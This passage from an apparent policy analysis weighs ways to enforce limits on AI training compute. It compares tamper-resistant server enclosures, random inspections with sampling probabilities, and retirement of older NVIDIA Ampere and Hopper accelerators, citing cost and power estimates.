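This kind of monitoring also conflicts with encryption, because CC mode blocks other devices from reading the accelerator's memory. A Hopper owner would have to choose between monitoring and encrypted host traffic unless NVIDIA changed the firmware. Petrie and Aarne suggest that NVIDIA may have to change it anyway to make confidential computing efficient across several servers. Ampere owners would not face this choice, because Ampere has no full CC mode.

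The server's management controller is another place for a guarantee processor. In some newer servers it sits on a replaceable module, and it already has access to measurements such as power use. But the main data doesn't pass through the controller, so a guarantee processor there would be easier to deceive than an interlock.

### An enclosure around a server or rack

Wires that an attacker can't reach don't need encryption. An enclosure around an eight-accelerator Hopper server would contain the host, the PCIe connections, the accelerators and all the NVLink connections between them. An interlock inside the enclosure would encrypt any data leaving it. This is the most complete of the alternatives because NVLink could stay in plaintext at full speed.

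Petrie and Aarne write that an enclosure that only has to reveal tampering can use fairly simple methods, such as the seals and cameras that inspectors use to monitor nuclear material. An enclosure that disables the accelerator in response to tampering needs sensors and probably a battery, but it can enforce a limit on future use even if the owner is willing to be caught.

They also suggest an enclosure that derives a secret key from the electrical properties of a mesh in its walls. Cutting the mesh would change the key, so the server could no longer sign reports or decrypt its data. The enclosure would need no battery. But deriving the key might take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks, so the enclosure might also need active sensors.

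Losing the key would disable the accelerator only if the accelerator needed the key for something essential, such as decrypting its firmware. But an attacker who obtained one decrypted copy of that firmware could use it on every machine, and a single employee of the manufacturer could leak a copy.

Some small devices already have strong enclosures. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, four devices had the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US government standard for cryptographic hardware, and researchers had not publicly broken any of them. Those devices are security processors, which produce far less heat than an AI server. Eight H100s can draw 5.6 kilowatts, and the accelerators in an NVL72 rack can draw about 86 kilowatts, so an enclosure for them has to let air or coolant through without giving an attacker a way in.

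Larger enclosures would reduce the number needed, but technicians would have to open each one more often. If all the Hopper chips in Epoch AI's estimates were in eight-accelerator servers, enclosing each server separately would take about 740,000 enclosures. If 5% of accelerators needed repair each year, technicians would have to open about a third of these servers annually, while a 72-accelerator rack would need three or four repairs. Each repair would require a trusted technician or a new inspection, though the owner could wait until several accelerators had failed before repairing them.

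Petrie and Aarne guess that developers might tolerate a 5% increase in cost if regulation required the system. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 costs about $25,000, so 5% of the accelerators' price would be $10,000 per eight-accelerator server, or about $5.4 billion for all the H100s and H200s alone. These figures are a budget rather than an estimate of what the enclosures would cost, since nobody has built one for an AI server at scale.

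Even a well-built enclosure does not cover accelerators diverted before sealing, and a state might still defeat it. For fleets owned by large commercial companies, though, tamper evidence and regular visits may be enough, because secretly opening thousands of servers would involve many employees and carry a high risk of discovery.

### Inspection

Inspectors could check that each server has only the approved network cards and cables, and that its seals are intact. They would not need NVIDIA's cooperation or any change to the accelerator. Inspection is easier because a few owners hold most of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI computing power in the fourth quarter of 2025.

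Nor would inspectors have to open every machine. If a fraction f of servers have forbidden connections and inspectors check n at random, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of servers are altered, checking 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. In a fleet of 740,000 servers, 1% would be 7,400 servers with about 59,000 accelerators, which could perform 10^26 operations in about seven weeks at the speed assumed earlier. If only one server in 10,000 is altered, checking 300 gives only a 3% chance of finding one, and getting to 95% would take about 30,000 checks.

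This calculation assumes that inspectors know where all the servers are and that the operator can't restore the wiring before they arrive. Frequent unannounced visits or permanent cameras would help with the wiring, but finding undeclared servers is harder. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, and a random sample of declared servers would not include those chips.

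Inspection also can't show what the accelerators have computed. A server with approved wiring could train a forbidden model over its approved connections, unless an interlock or trustworthy records covered that traffic. On Hopper, inspectors could confirm that NVLink still connects only the eight accelerators in the server, but they couldn't tell what data had passed over it.

### Retirement

Owners could also retire the chips and replace them with ones that can encrypt every link. This looks affordable for Ampere chips. The A100s and A800s in Epoch AI's estimates have the computing power of about 127,000 B200s, which would cost $4.7 billion at Epoch's assumed price of $37,000 each. The replacements would draw about 150 megawatts at full power instead of about 400. Owners would also have to pay for new servers and installation, but the lower power use gives them a reason to switch eventually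 anyway.

Replacing Hopper would be a much larger undertaking, requiring about 1.8 million B200s worth $68 billion, or roughly two quarters of NVIDIA's shipments at its mid-2025 rate. AI companies couldn't use those B200s to expand, and most already want more chips than they can buy. For many Hopper owners, an enclosure would probably be cheaper. Alternatively, they could run each accelerator as a separate encrypted machine and give up NVLink.

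Retiring the old chips closes the NVLink gap only if nobody can use them afterwards. An owner who replaces 10,000 A100s has a reason to sell them, possibly to a buyer inspectors don't know about. A buy-back programme would therefore have to pay at least the second-hand price, record each chip's identity and have witnesses watch its destruction.
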